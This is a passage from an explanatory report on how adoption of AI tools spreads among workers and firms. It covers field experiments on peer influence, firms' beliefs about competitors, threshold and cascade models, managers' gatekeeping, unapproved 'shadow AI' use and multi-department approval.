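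The closest thing to a randomised test is the Copilot experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. More than 90% of the workers given a licence used it at least once in six months, although the typical worker had only one close colleague with access. Access was therefore nearly enough to get workers to try this office assistant, and few can have been waiting for several colleagues to try it first. However, the firms had recruited these workers for a study of the tool, and some firms offered training, so other employees might need more encouragement.

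Workers with more licensed colleagues did not use Copilot much more often. On average, licensed workers used it in 41% of weeks. By the largest estimate, having the typical share of licensed colleagues (11.9%) rather than none raised predicted use by only 0.65 percentage points. Use varied far more between firms, from an average of 6.3% of weeks at one to 75% at another.

Firms only had to allocate 50 of their licences at random and could have up to 300, so the small association with colleagues' licences does not measure peer influence. A colleague with a licence might also never have used it. It is still useful to compare this association with the large ones among Microsoft's engineers. Part of the difference may come from how visible each tool's work is to colleagues.

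It is therefore plausible that colleagues influence whether workers try an AI tool, especially when they can see its results, but the size of that influence is unknown. If most of the association at Microsoft came from shared work and instructions, a few more enthusiasts in a reluctant department would make little difference.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A company could test this by randomly varying how many of a worker's colleagues are trained to use an AI tool. Suppose it has 400 teams of eight people, all of whom already have access to an agent. The company trains nobody in 100 of the teams, and trains one, two or three randomly chosen members per team in the other three groups of 100. Researchers then count how many of the untrained people start using the agent.

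Because chance decides which teams have trained members, the four groups of teams will have similar work, managers and instructions on average. If untrained people adopt more often when they have trained teammates, similarity between teammates can't be the reason. The company would have to avoid announcing which teams it picked, or managers might push everyone in those teams to adopt.

Varying the number of trained members per team would also show whether adopters reinforce each other. Suppose 5% of untrained people start using the agent in teams with no trained members, and 10% in teams with one. If each trained colleague has an independent effect, about 15% should start using it in teams with two and 19% in teams with three. If 30% did in teams with three, that would be good evidence of reinforcement. The researchers should look at the first few weeks, because newly persuaded people will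 soon start to influence their teammates too.

They should also record who works with whom before the rollout. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper based on a field experiment, indicates that adopting AI changes people's ties. If people form ties with AI users after adopting, a network measured later will make it look as if those users had persuaded them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided this problem for reviewer peers by using code reviews from before January.

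People can also learn from an AI system's work without meeting another user. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned AI-generated feedback and then tracked the use of language models in later research. Receiving the feedback raised adoption by a relative 5.29% within 12 months. Similarly, an engineer who reviews an agent's code may be persuaded by the code itself, whatever they think of the colleague who submitted it. To separate the effect of the work from the colleague's influence, the company could show some untrained people examples of the agent's work without telling them that a teammate used it.

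Existing records could provide an easier but less conclusive test. Researchers could compare engineers who have the same skip-level manager but different reviewer peers, in the same week. An instruction to the whole department would affect all of these engineers, so it couldn't explain why those with more adopting reviewers were more likely to try the tool. Engineers who review each other's code might still adopt it because they have similar tasks. To check for this, researchers could test whether an engineer's first use is also associated with adoption by reviewers several weeks later. Later adoption can't have influenced the engineer, so a strong association would suggest a common cause.

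### Why people keep using a tool

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that at Microsoft, greater use among reviewer peers was associated with about as large a rise in retention as in trial. Reviewer peers are the colleagues most able to help with a problem or show how they solved it. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher, summed up the results for LeadDev as "Trying is social; staying is about fit." The results support the claim that fit matters for staying better than the implication that colleagues stop mattering after trial.

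The figures may understate how much colleagues affect retention. People who try a tool when nobody around them uses it are probably keener than average, so we would expect them to keep using it. Yet engineers who tried the agent with many users around them continued more often. Common causes could also explain this difference, because a department where the agent works well would have both more users and better retention.

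Fit with an engineer's work also matters. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week before the rollout had 31% higher odds of continuing than those who had created none. Adopters of Copilot CLI or Claude Code merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers' model predicted they would have without the tools. If that estimate is right, many people who kept using the tools had a good reason unrelated to their colleagues.

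Engineers who had used Copilot in code editors on at least 60 days in the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who hadn't used it in that period. But earlier users, however often they had used it, had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing with the CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers were open to AI tools but could easily return to the one they knew. Another possibility is that people who like trying new tools try many that they don't need.

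Heavy users of the older tool were more likely to try the new one, and their lower retention didn't cancel that out. With the earlier illustrative values, 1,000 engineers with no previous use would produce 20 new users in a week, eight of whom would continue. Among 1,000 heavy users, 36 would try the new tool and about 13 would continue. Counting only first use would overstate the difference between the groups, while comparing only retention would reverse it.

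Social encouragement can also lead people to try a tool they are likely to abandon. Miller and colleagues cite research by Lambiase and colleagues suggesting that strong social influence can backfire when it gives developers expectations the tool doesn't meet. In their own interviews, Miller and colleagues found that managers who demanded quick productivity gains without allowing time for learning could leave developers too busy to learn the skills that would save them time. A developer with five enthusiastic colleagues and a demanding manager might therefore try a tool and give it up within days.

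At Microsoft, the researchers measured retention for only the first two weeks after first use, and they recorded colleagues' use in the week when each engineer started. They therefore can't tell whether people stop when their colleagues stop, which would affect whether adoption unravels. Use can fall considerably over time. In the Copilot licence experiment, 55% of workers with licences used the tool each week at first, but that share settled at about 37% in the final two months.

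Among American employees more broadly, Makridis found that growth in AI use since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent users, rather than from first-time users. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users was moving to frequent use between surveys. A threshold for first use does little to explain this kind of growth, since these people had already adopted AI.

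## Do firms invest in AI because other firms do?

Engineers can use a coding agent only if their employer provides it, so firms must decide before colleagues can influence each other. Firms may also influence other firms. Economists have tested this with randomised experiments, which avoid the main weakness of the Microsoft evidence, where similar people or firms may adopt at the same time without influencing each other.

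### An experiment with 3,300 firms

Researchers can change what a firm believes about its competitors, even though they can't make those competitors buy AI. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) changed firms' beliefs about their competitors through a regular survey of senior executives run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. They did so in late 2025, with a sample of 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries.

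An executive at a small Portuguese retailer, for example, estimated what share of similar Portuguese retailers had invested in AI by June 2025, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the actual shares, taken from an earlier round of the survey. Afterwards, all the executives predicted how many of these peers would invest over the next 12 months, and how much of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

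On average, firms underestimated their domestic peers' AI investment by 14 percentage points and their foreign peers' by seven. Around 80% of firms guessed too low, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Larger firms were further off, possibly because they see themselves as market leaders.

| | Firms without the figures | Firms with the figures | Difference (percentage points) |
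|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of domestic peers investing in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% | 4.3 |
| Expected share of German, French and Italian peers | 28.2% | 31.5% | 3.3 |
| Share of own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% | 1.8 |

The two groups had used AI at almost the same rate before the experiment (69% and 70%).

Firms received the domestic and foreign figures together, so Baumann and colleagues used the firms' initial errors to separate the two effects. A firm that had guessed the foreign share correctly but the domestic share 30 points too low learned something new only from the domestic figure. They compared firms that had made similar errors, only some of which saw the figures. They estimated that a one-point increase in the expected share of domestic peers investing in AI raised a firm's own planned AI investment by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.224,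 which is not statistically different from zero.

The domestic estimate of 0.570 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90. It also depends partly on the negative foreign estimate, which may be noise. If foreign peers had no effect, a domestic effect of about 0.42 would be enough for the 4.3-point change in expectations to produce the 1.8-point change in plans.

### What the 0.570 measures

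The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about domestic peers affect investment plans, but it provides much less evidence about whether adoption by some firms causes others to adopt.

One problem is that the expectation is a share of firms, while the plan is a share of one firm's investment budget. If every firm that already invests in AI raises AI's share of its investment budget from 8% to 10%, the number of firms investing in AI stays the same.

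Baumann and colleagues also estimated the effect on whether a firm planned any AI investment, so that both sides of the relationship are measured as shares of firms. The estimate was similar, at 0.544, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 1.31. The data are compatible with either no effect on the number of firms investing or a very strong one.

The main result also comes mostly from the 2,311 firms that already used AI, among which the estimated effect on budgets was 0.561. The 1,005 firms that didn't use AI matter most for a threshold model of first adoption. Learning the domestic figure barely changed these firms' expectations about domestic peers, so the researchers couldn't reliably estimate how such expectations affect their plans.

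Plans can also differ greatly from what firms do. About three quarters of the firms that didn't receive the figures planned to put some of their investment into AI over the next 12 months, but only about 28% of firms in the earlier round had invested in it by June 2025. Some of the firms planning to invest may have been counting very small sums, and others may never carry out their plans. Those that do invest may buy licences that few of their workers use.

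A German experiment provides better evidence on behaviour. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) gave randomly chosen firms information about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption rates in their industry. The information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. It also made them more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This shows that changing a firm's beliefs can change its behaviour. However, these beliefs were about productivity, and news of other firms' adoption was only part of the information that changed them.

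### A weaker result for AI in Italy

In an earlier experiment, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025, *The Innovation Race*) had about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey estimate what share of their competitors used AI or robots. Half of the firms then learned the actual share. The other half had guessed 24.6 percentage points too low on average.

The information raised firms' estimates of the share of competitors that would use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. Firms also reported whether they intended to use each technology by then. The last two columns of the table show how much the probability of intending to adopt rose, in percentage points, for each one-point increase in the share of competitors expected to adopt.

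| Technology | Intended to use it, without the information | Effect of the information (points) | Response per point | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |

The effect on robots was large, but neither effect on AI was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues suggest that more firms already intended to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and that most AI use was still experimental, so firms felt less pressure to follow. Another possibility is that manufacturers took the figure, which combined AI with robots, as news mainly about robots.

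The survey also had a flaw that let about 95% of firms change their first guess after seeing the correct answer, and some apparently did. The researchers therefore had to predict the initial guesses from each firm's characteristics, which adds noise and makes real effects harder to detect.

The European and Italian results for AI seem to conflict because they measure different things. In the European experiment, news about competitors affected how much firms planned to spend on AI. The Italian experiment found no clear effect on whether firms planned to use it, and the European estimate for whether firms would invest was also inconclusive. A plausible reading is that such news leads existing users to invest more but does less to bring in new ones.

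Neither experiment has yet shown what firms did afterwards. The registration of the Italian study, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes a plan to ask some of the firms about their actual adoption a year later.

### How steep the response must be

These estimates matter for the threshold model because adoption can tip only if firms respond strongly enough to each other. Let *r* be the share of firms that invest in AI, and let *G*(*r*) be the share that would invest if all firms expected a share *r* to invest. *G* plays the same role as the distribution of thresholds in Granovetter's crowd, so adoption stops changing when *r* = *G*(*r*).

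For adoption to tip from a low level to a high one, the curve must have more than one resting point. Suppose there are two, at 20% and 70%. Then *G* rises by 50 points as *r* rises by 50 points, so its average slope between them is 1. Unless the slope is 1 the whole way, it exceeds 1 somewhere. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, there is only one resting point and adoption cannot tip.

A slope below 1 still magnifies any outside push. Suppose the slope is a constant *b* and a subsidy persuades an extra 1% of firms to invest. Their investment persuades another *b*%, whose investment persuades another *b*²%, and so on. The total is

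1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*).

The European figure of 0.570 measures a change in budgets, not in the share of firms investing, so it can only illustrate this multiplier. If it did apply to shares of firms, the multiplier would be about 2.3, and a subsidy that directly led 1% of firms to invest would eventually lead 2.3% to do so. Even then, given the confidence interval, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to almost ten. The Italian estimates for AI are in the right units, and the upper ends of their intervals imply a multiplier of no more than about two.

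All these calculations assume that firms know how many others have invested. But firms respond to the adoption they perceive, and Baumann and colleagues found almost no relationship between a country's actual rate of AI investment and its firms' average guess of that rate. If firms notice only 0.3 points of each one-point rise in adoption, a response of 0.57 to perceived adoption becomes 0.17 to actual adoption, and the multiplier falls from 2.3 to 1.2.

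Firms may notice changes over time better than these differences between countries suggest. Still, poor information could stall adoption even among firms that would respond strongly if they knew the facts. Showing them the facts once may not be enough, since firms in the European experiment put only about a third of the weight on the new figure and the rest on their earlier guess.

### Why an average can hide a tipping point

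An average slope below 1 does not rule out tipping, because the slope may be much higher at some levels of adoption than at others. Suppose 10% of firms invest whatever others do, 30% never invest, and the other 60% each invest once the share of firms investing reaches their threshold. In one market, these thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the response curve has a slope of 0.6 throughout. In another, they are spread evenly between 30% and 50%, so the curve has a slope of 3 in that range and is flat elsewhere. The average slope is 0.6 in both markets.

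The table shows where adoption stops in each market if a government programme persuades some of the firms that would otherwise never invest.

| Firms that invest whatever others do | Final adoption, thresholds from 0% to 100% | Final adoption, thresholds from 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 29% | 73% | 29% |
| 31% | 78% | 91% |

In the first market, each firm that the programme persuades leads to another 1.5 adoptions. In the second, the programme seems to have no wider effect until it has persuaded more than 30% of firms, after which most of the remaining firms adopt too.

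To tell these markets apart, researchers would have to measure how firms respond at different levels of expected adoption. In the European experiment, Baumann and colleagues instead fitted a single straight-line response, and the information raised the average expectation only from about 24% to 28%. The results therefore provide little evidence of how firms would react if they expected half their peers to invest. The theoretical model behind the experiment also rules out tipping, because it assumes that the influence of other firms is too weak to create more than one resting point.

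### Rivals can encourage or discourage

Workers usually gain when a teammate becomes more productive, but a firm may lose when a competitor does. Whether this makes the firm more likely to adopt AI depends on how much adoption would change its profit. That difference can grow even while the firm's profit is falling.

Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100 when nobody in its market uses AI. The table shows its profit, before subtracting the cost of AI, in two hypothetical markets where competitors' adoption has different effects.

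| Situation | Profit without AI | Profit with AI | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor has AI | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| All have it, and customers leave firms without it | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| All have it, and most customers stay | 80 | 100 | 20 |

If customers leave firms that don't have AI, a firm might gain 50 by adopting it when no competitor has, and 60 when all of them have. Suppose AI costs 55. No firm would adopt it alone, but if the gain rises steadily with adoption, every firm will want it once more than half have it. This is called strategic complementarity, and it can produce a tipping point. It can also leave every firm worse off. Each earned 100 before anyone adopted AI, and each still earns 100 once everyone has, but now pays 55 for AI and keeps only 45.

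If most customers stay, the gain falls from 50 to 20 as other firms adopt. Suppose AI costs 40. The first adopters profit, but if the gain falls steadily, it no longer exceeds the cost once a third of firms have adopted. Adoption stalls there, even though all the firms are identical and know that AI works. Adding adopters might restart adoption in a threshold model, but it would not here, because each adopter makes AI less valuable to the rest. The slope of the response curve is therefore negative. With a slope of −0.5, for example, the multiplier is about 0.67, so a third of a subsidy's direct effect is lost as other firms decide not to invest.

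Menkhoff found signs of both effects. After learning how many competitors had adopted AI, firms that already used it cut their prices, which probably reduced their profit from AI. Firms that hadn't adopted it became more optimistic about their own business. This makes sense if they took the news as a sign that AI could work for them too, but we wouldn't expect it if they mainly feared being left behind.

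Baumann and colleagues also distinguish this kind of learning from competition. If firms mainly want to keep up with rivals, they should respond more in markets with many competitors. The estimates fit this: 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones. But the first figure is unreliable because the information did not shift those firms' domestic and foreign expectations separately enough to give a precise estimate. In Italy, Cullen and colleagues found a somewhat larger response to robots in concentrated markets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Firms in concentrated markets did respond, so competition is probably not the only cause.

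Competitive pressure can outlast learning as a reason to invest. Once a firm knows whether AI suits its work, it has little to learn from another adopter, but a new competitor with lower costs still puts pressure on it. What firms learn also depends on adopters' results. The figures in these experiments showed how many firms had invested, but not whether the investment had paid off. If firms could see their competitors' results, disappointing results might discourage them from investing.

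### Why influence may stop at a border

In the European experiment, firms believed the foreign figures and revised their expectations about foreign peers, but didn't change their own plans in response. They even took higher investment abroad as a sign that their domestic peers would invest more. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms didn't change their plans because foreign firms compete with them less directly, or work under conditions too different for their choices to be informative.

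For firms in Germany, France and Italy, the "foreign" figure also included their own country, which could have blurred the comparison. The results were similar in the other nine countries, which don't have this problem, with an estimated response of 0.515 to domestic peers and −0.232 to foreign ones.

If influence stops at national borders, small differences between countries can grow. With a slope of 0.57, measured in shares of firms, an underlying difference of ten percentage points between two countries would become an adoption gap of about 23 points. Baumann and colleagues say such gaps are likely to reinforce themselves. But with a slope below 1, the gap would close if its original cause disappeared, for example if the lagging country caught up in skills. Two otherwise identical countries could stay at different levels of adoption only if the slope were above 1 somewhere on the curve.

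Influence may also be concentrated within countries. In the study of hyperlinks between company websites introduced in the first section, Dahlke and colleagues found "a rather closed system of AI adopters" in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They used a language model to identify adopters from the text of more than 1.1 million websites.

AI adoption was associated with both a firm's exposure to AI knowledge and how well embedded the firm was in the network through which that knowledge spread. Dahlke and colleagues repeated the analysis with representative survey data from Swiss firms.

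A closed group of adopters could stall wider adoption for the reason Morris gave, if firms outside it have too few ties to adopters. However, the links between AI firms may be a result of adopting AI rather than a cause. The data are from 2022 and describe an early group of specialists better than the many firms that have since bought chatbots and assistants. Hyperlinks probably also show ties between partners better than ties between competitors, because companies have little reason to send customers to a competitor's website.

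Physical distance had a similar effect in the early spread of AI in the United States. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) studied online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 in 722 local labour markets. They measured how far each market was from the nearest AI hotspot, a place that had produced at least 1,000 AI papers and patents before 2007. Growth in the share of jobs requiring AI skills was 17% lower for every additional 200 kilometres from a hotspot.

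State borders accounted for about a fifth of this effect. This is surprising because firms on both sides share a language, a currency and most of their laws. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to move to another state, so AI specialists take their knowledge across state borders less often. Travel times and time zones made no difference once the researchers took distance into account, so difficulty in meeting or working together doesn't seem to be the reason.

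This is weaker evidence about whether adopters influence one another, because Hunt and colleagues measured distance from the places where researchers developed AI, not from other firms that used it. Distance clearly slowed hiring for AI research and for adapting AI to new purposes, but the evidence that it slowed ordinary adoption was mixed. A firm can now subscribe to an AI service from anywhere, so distance probably matters less for access than it did in 2019. It may still matter for a firm that needs specialists to connect an agent to its own systems.

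## What changes when some ties count more than others?

Most of the models so far give every adopting contact equal weight. But one manager can forbid a tool that ten colleagues recommend, and a software supplier can switch on an AI feature for all its customers on the same day. Firms also have reason to watch a fast-growing rival more closely than a failing one.

Some of these ties carry more weight than others, and a threshold model can allow for that. Authority is harder to fit in, because someone who can grant or withdraw access decides for other people, regardless of their thresholds.

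### Copying the winners

Almirall and colleagues gave ties unequal weight in their simulation of 1,000 firms. Firms that copied the crowd adopted a digital technology once the share of their neighbours that had adopted it reached a threshold, which averaged 70%. Firms that copied winners had the same thresholds but counted only neighbours worth more than themselves.

Suppose a firm adopts once 70% of the neighbours it counts have adopted. It has four neighbours, and the only adopter among them is worth more than the firm. If the firm copies the crowd, it counts all four, so adoption is 25% and it waits until three have adopted. If it copies winners, it counts only neighbours worth more than itself. When it is worth more than the other three, only the adopter counts, so the share is 100% and the firm adopts. If any of the three is also worth more than the firm, the share is at most 50% and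 it waits. If the firm and those three neighbours are similar, the firm has a one-in-four chance of being worth the most among them. Their order changes over time, so a firm that waits may get another chance to adopt.

A run counted as a cascade if adoption rose from 10% to 50% of firms within 45 periods and gained at least two percentage points in a single period. Cascades occurred in 99% of runs when firms copied winners and in none when they copied the crowd. In a third version, where each firm had a fixed chance of adopting regardless of its neighbours, adoption typically reached 50%, but too slowly to count as a cascade.

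Copying winners produces cascades because firms ignore non-adopters that have fallen behind. When Almirall and colleagues still counted only successful adopters but divided by the total number of a firm's neighbours, the cascades disappeared.

The arrangement of ties mattered too. The researchers began with a ring-like network that tied firms to their nearest neighbours, then replaced some ties with random ones. Cascades almost never occurred when up to 20% of ties were random. They occurred in 48% of runs at 40%, and in 94% when all ties were random. Almirall and colleagues put the tipping point at 41%. Random ties shorten the paths between firms and also reduce clustering, so the researchers could not tell which change made cascades more common. But most of the shortening came before cascades became common. The average path fell from 30 steps to about seven by the time 20% of ties were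 random, so short paths alone don't seem to be enough.

The next table shows how often cascades occurred when the researchers placed the same initial adopters in different positions.

| Position of the first adopters | Ring with 40% random ties | Network with a few very well-connected firms |
|---|---|---|
| Together in one close-knit group | 16% | 63% |
| Chosen at random | 47% | 33% |
| On many of the shortest paths between other firms | 88% | 100% |
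| Firms with the most ties | 86% | 100% |

The position of easily persuaded firms mattered at least as much. When both the initial adopters and the easily persuaded firms were placed at random, 51% of runs produced a cascade. Moving only the easily persuaded firms to well-connected positions raised this to 100% and cut the typical time to reach half the firms from 54 periods to 24.

### What the firm simulation assumes

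These results depend heavily on how successful adopters are. In the main simulations, adopters earned an average return of 150% per period, ten times the 15% that conventional firms earned. After five periods at these rates, an adopter would be worth about 98 times its initial value and a conventional firm about twice. Most adopters therefore soon become winners, and their success is visible to everyone.

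When Almirall and colleagues reduced the advantage to 1.5 times the normal return, there were no cascades. Cascades occurred in 8% of runs at twice the normal return, 60% at three times and 89% at five times. AI's benefits are unlikely to be as visible to rivals as the larger of these advantages. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated a 24% rise in merged pull requests, which is a different measure from a firm's return, but other companies would struggle to notice a gain of that kind.

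With four ties per firm, no cascades occurred when firms needed two successful adopters. With 50 ties per firm, cascades occurred in 53% to 68% of runs, provided that roughly 0.5% to 2% of firms had adopted at the start. When firms needed three successful adopters, cascades were most common (43%) when the initial adopters were placed together, which had been the worst choice on the ring. This fits the earlier comparison of close-knit groups and long ties.

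With 100 or more ties per firm, cascades disappeared even under the original rule. A few adopters may be too small a share of so many neighbours to meet a firm's threshold, as at the upper edge of Watts's cascade window. Almirall and colleagues instead connect the result to the limited number of peers that people can follow, but this is less likely because nothing in the model limits a firm's attention.

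Almirall and colleagues did not calibrate their model, and they deliberately chose settings near the tipping point to make differences clear. The 99% and 0% figures therefore show that copying winners can spread a technology where copying the crowd fails, but not that firms choose AI this way. The experiments on firms' beliefs don't settle this either, because they gave firms no information about competitors' results.

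### A few strong ties among many weak ones

The same limit implies that a cascade should be almost impossible to start in large workplaces where people exchange messages with hundreds of colleagues. Unicomb, Iñiguez and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reentrant phase transitions in threshold driven contagion on multiplex networks* that this changes when ties have unequal weights.

One model divides a network into layers, such as a sparse layer of close relationships and a dense layer of acquaintances. Under its main rule, a person adopts once their adopting contacts make up a given share of the total weight of all their contacts.

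For example, suppose an engineer has three close colleagues, each with a weight of 10, and 60 acquaintances, each with a weight of 0.1. One close colleague accounts for 10 of the total weight of 36, or 28%, which is above a threshold of 18%. If all 63 ties had equal weight, one adopter would account for only 1.6%. When everyone has ties like these and the close ties connect people at random across the company, a single adopter can start a cascade, because each person who adopts passes the tool on to two more close colleagues. The acquaintances hardly affect the spread.

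Unicomb and colleagues found that such networks can alternate between allowing cascades and blocking them as the number of ties grows. In a sparse network, cascades spread through the weaker layer because there are too few strong ties to connect people. As both layers gain ties, cascades stop because one weak contact can't convert someone who has so many. With more ties still, the strong ties form a connected network and cascades become possible again, even when people have hundreds or thousands of ties each. The researchers saw the same pattern when they simulated adoption on the ties of 370,000 Twitter users. On average, each user exchanged mentions with about five others and had 163 ties through following.

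Strong ties can also block adoption. If all 60 of the engineer's acquaintances adopt but the three close colleagues don't, the adopters supply 6/36, or 17%, of the influence on the engineer, who doesn't adopt. If a group's members have all their close ties inside it and all their acquaintances outside, 83% of the influence on each member comes from within. That is the same cohesion as the team of six that kept adoption out in Morris's model, but counting contacts would not reveal it, because only three of each person's 63 ties are inside the group.

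The weights in these simulations are assumptions. To apply the result to an AI tool, a researcher would have to measure how much each kind of colleague influences adoption, and no study appears to have done so for this purpose.

### Managers as gatekeepers

Managers may influence their teams by example, as the Microsoft data suggest, but they can also decide what their teams may use. If a manager refuses to allow a service, support from colleagues can't make up for it, however many of them are enthusiastic.

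Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how information affects such decisions. In November 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Each manager watched a randomly chosen video of about two minutes. One video covered research on AI's productivity gains, another covered research on the jobs it might displace, and the control gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then reported whether they planned to expand AI in their teams and whether they would argue for more of it in their organisation.

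The video about jobs reduced both measures by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with about half of the control group. The number of people they planned to employ also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not simply choosing staff over software. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already optimistic. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, it raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

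Random assignment makes it clear that the videos changed the managers' answers. But the managers were stating intentions minutes after watching, and some may have said what seemed to fit the video. They also came from an online panel whose members are unusually comfortable with digital tools, and nearly 75% said their teams already used AI at least a few times a week. A manager who feels more cautious after a video may still find it hard to take a tool away from a team that relies on it.

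If the effect lasts, news about layoffs could be another common cause that looks like contagion. Teams in many companies might stop expanding their use of AI in the same month because each manager reacted to the news independently.

In a threshold model, an employee without permission to use an AI service acts like an immune person. In the earlier random networks with a threshold of 0.18, a tiny seed could not start a cascade if managers withheld permission from half of employees at random. If they withheld it from whole teams instead, adoption could still spread within the teams that had permission. A manager can remove this immunity in an afternoon by granting permission.

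### How AI gets into a company

Whose tie decides adoption depends on how a company obtains AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. In at least 5% of firms, therefore, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it in any function. Other firms had adopted AI, but none of their workers used it for their tasks.

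When a company buys AI centrally, one decision can give thousands of people access. This effect is very uneven because a few large firms employ most workers. According to Federal Reserve figures reported by TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and 26.6% of employment. A company-wide decision at an average firm in the first group therefore covers about 220 times as many workers as one in the second.

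A central purchase doesn't determine how much people use the tool. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, a workspace that companies buy and administer centrally. The researchers all worked for OpenAI, which sells the product, as staff or paid contractors. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text and code that the product generated grew about sevenfold overall and nearly fourfold among companies that already had it at the start. For every 100 units generated at the start, the total rose by about 600, and companies that had already bought the product accounted for nearly 300 of those, or about half the growth. Colleagues may have contributed to that half by influencing each other, but the same people using the product more would also raise the total.

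Some AI comes with software that a company already has. *Between Policy and Practice* (2026) describes a company that licensed Copilot through its existing Office 365 agreement. Compliance staff and top management led the choice and preferred established vendors. OpenAI has likewise added Codex, its coding agent, to the ChatGPT Enterprise bundle. A supplier can provide access in a day this way, but people may not use the new feature. Chatterji and colleagues note that ChatGPT still generated the overwhelming majority of the output in the period they studied.

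A supplier can create a large, scattered seed. Suppose a new feature appears on everyone's screen in the four-tie network from the section on jumps. If 8% of people tried it out of curiosity and kept using it, adoption would stop at about 14%, but if 12% did so, everyone would eventually adopt. A slightly more prominent button could turn the first outcome into the second at every customer's company at about the same time, even if the companies had no ties to each other.

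Employees also bring in AI themselves. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from employers (42%), and 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. At two of the three companies in *Between Policy and Practice*, employees used ChatGPT without approval, and one had an informal agreement that developers would do so in their "private time". According to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), unapproved use also comes through AI features inside business software, so a supplier's default can bypass a company's approval process.

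A ban may therefore do more to hide AI use than to stop it. In the same global study, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use. If five of an engineer's ten colleagues use a tool but three of them hide it, the engineer sees 20% adoption instead of 50%. Hidden use doesn't count towards anyone's threshold, so each person who adopts in secret has to find their own reason to start.

*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in Germany, widespread informal use of AI can bring only limited productivity gains when organisations don't integrate it into their work. An employee can paste text into a chatbot alone, but only the company can grant an agent the access it needs to update customer records.

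### When everyone must agree

Granting that access may require approval from several departments. Security staff may ask what an agent could leak, IT staff may ask which systems it can change, and lawyers may ask who is responsible if it agrees to a bad contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that legal and compliance teams may be unable to approve agents while responsibility remains unsettled. Customers, insurers and lenders may also refuse to deal with the company until it can say who is responsible. Some banks already block other parties' agents from customer accounts.

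Interviews with security staff in finance provide similar evidence. In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a team leader said that staff must justify AI outputs in internal compliance reviews before using them to decide how to respond to an incident. A security officer said auditors would not accept a conclusion that staff could not explain. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of 12 companies, found that experiments were further along than everyday use, most clearly at four of the companies. Human evaluation was the check they trusted, but it was also a bottleneck.

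One objection can be enough to restrict adoption. In June 2026, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, reports that Anthropic required data to be stored for at least 30 days. Microsoft's objection to this requirement did not depend on how useful employees found the model. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*, describes the ban as temporary.

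It is harder to say how much joint approval holds agents back overall. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Capgemini survey in which only 2% of 1,500 large organisations had fully scaled their use of agents. Approval problems may be part of the reason, but cost, unreliable results or a lack of suitable work may be too.

Requiring everyone to agree has very different effects from requiring enough peers to adopt. Suppose each of ten colleagues has a 50% chance of having adopted a tool. The chance that at least three have is about 95%. If each of three approvers has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three do is only 12.5%. Having 20 colleagues instead of ten makes three adopters almost certain, while having five approvers instead of three cuts the chance of approval to about 3%. (Real approvers influence each other, so their decisions are not independent. A satisfied security team may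 reassure the lawyers, for example.)

Unicomb and colleagues studied a related rule, under which a person adopts only when the share of adopters reaches the threshold in every layer of the network. Cascades then occurred only at low thresholds. They disappeared when no two people had a tie in more than one layer, because a single adopter could never bring someone to the threshold in both layers.

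Approvers may have thresholds too. A bank's lawyers might accept agents once 30% of similar banks use them, while the security team needs 10% and the IT department 15%. The bank's threshold is then 30%, the highest of the three, so adding an approver can raise it but not lower it.

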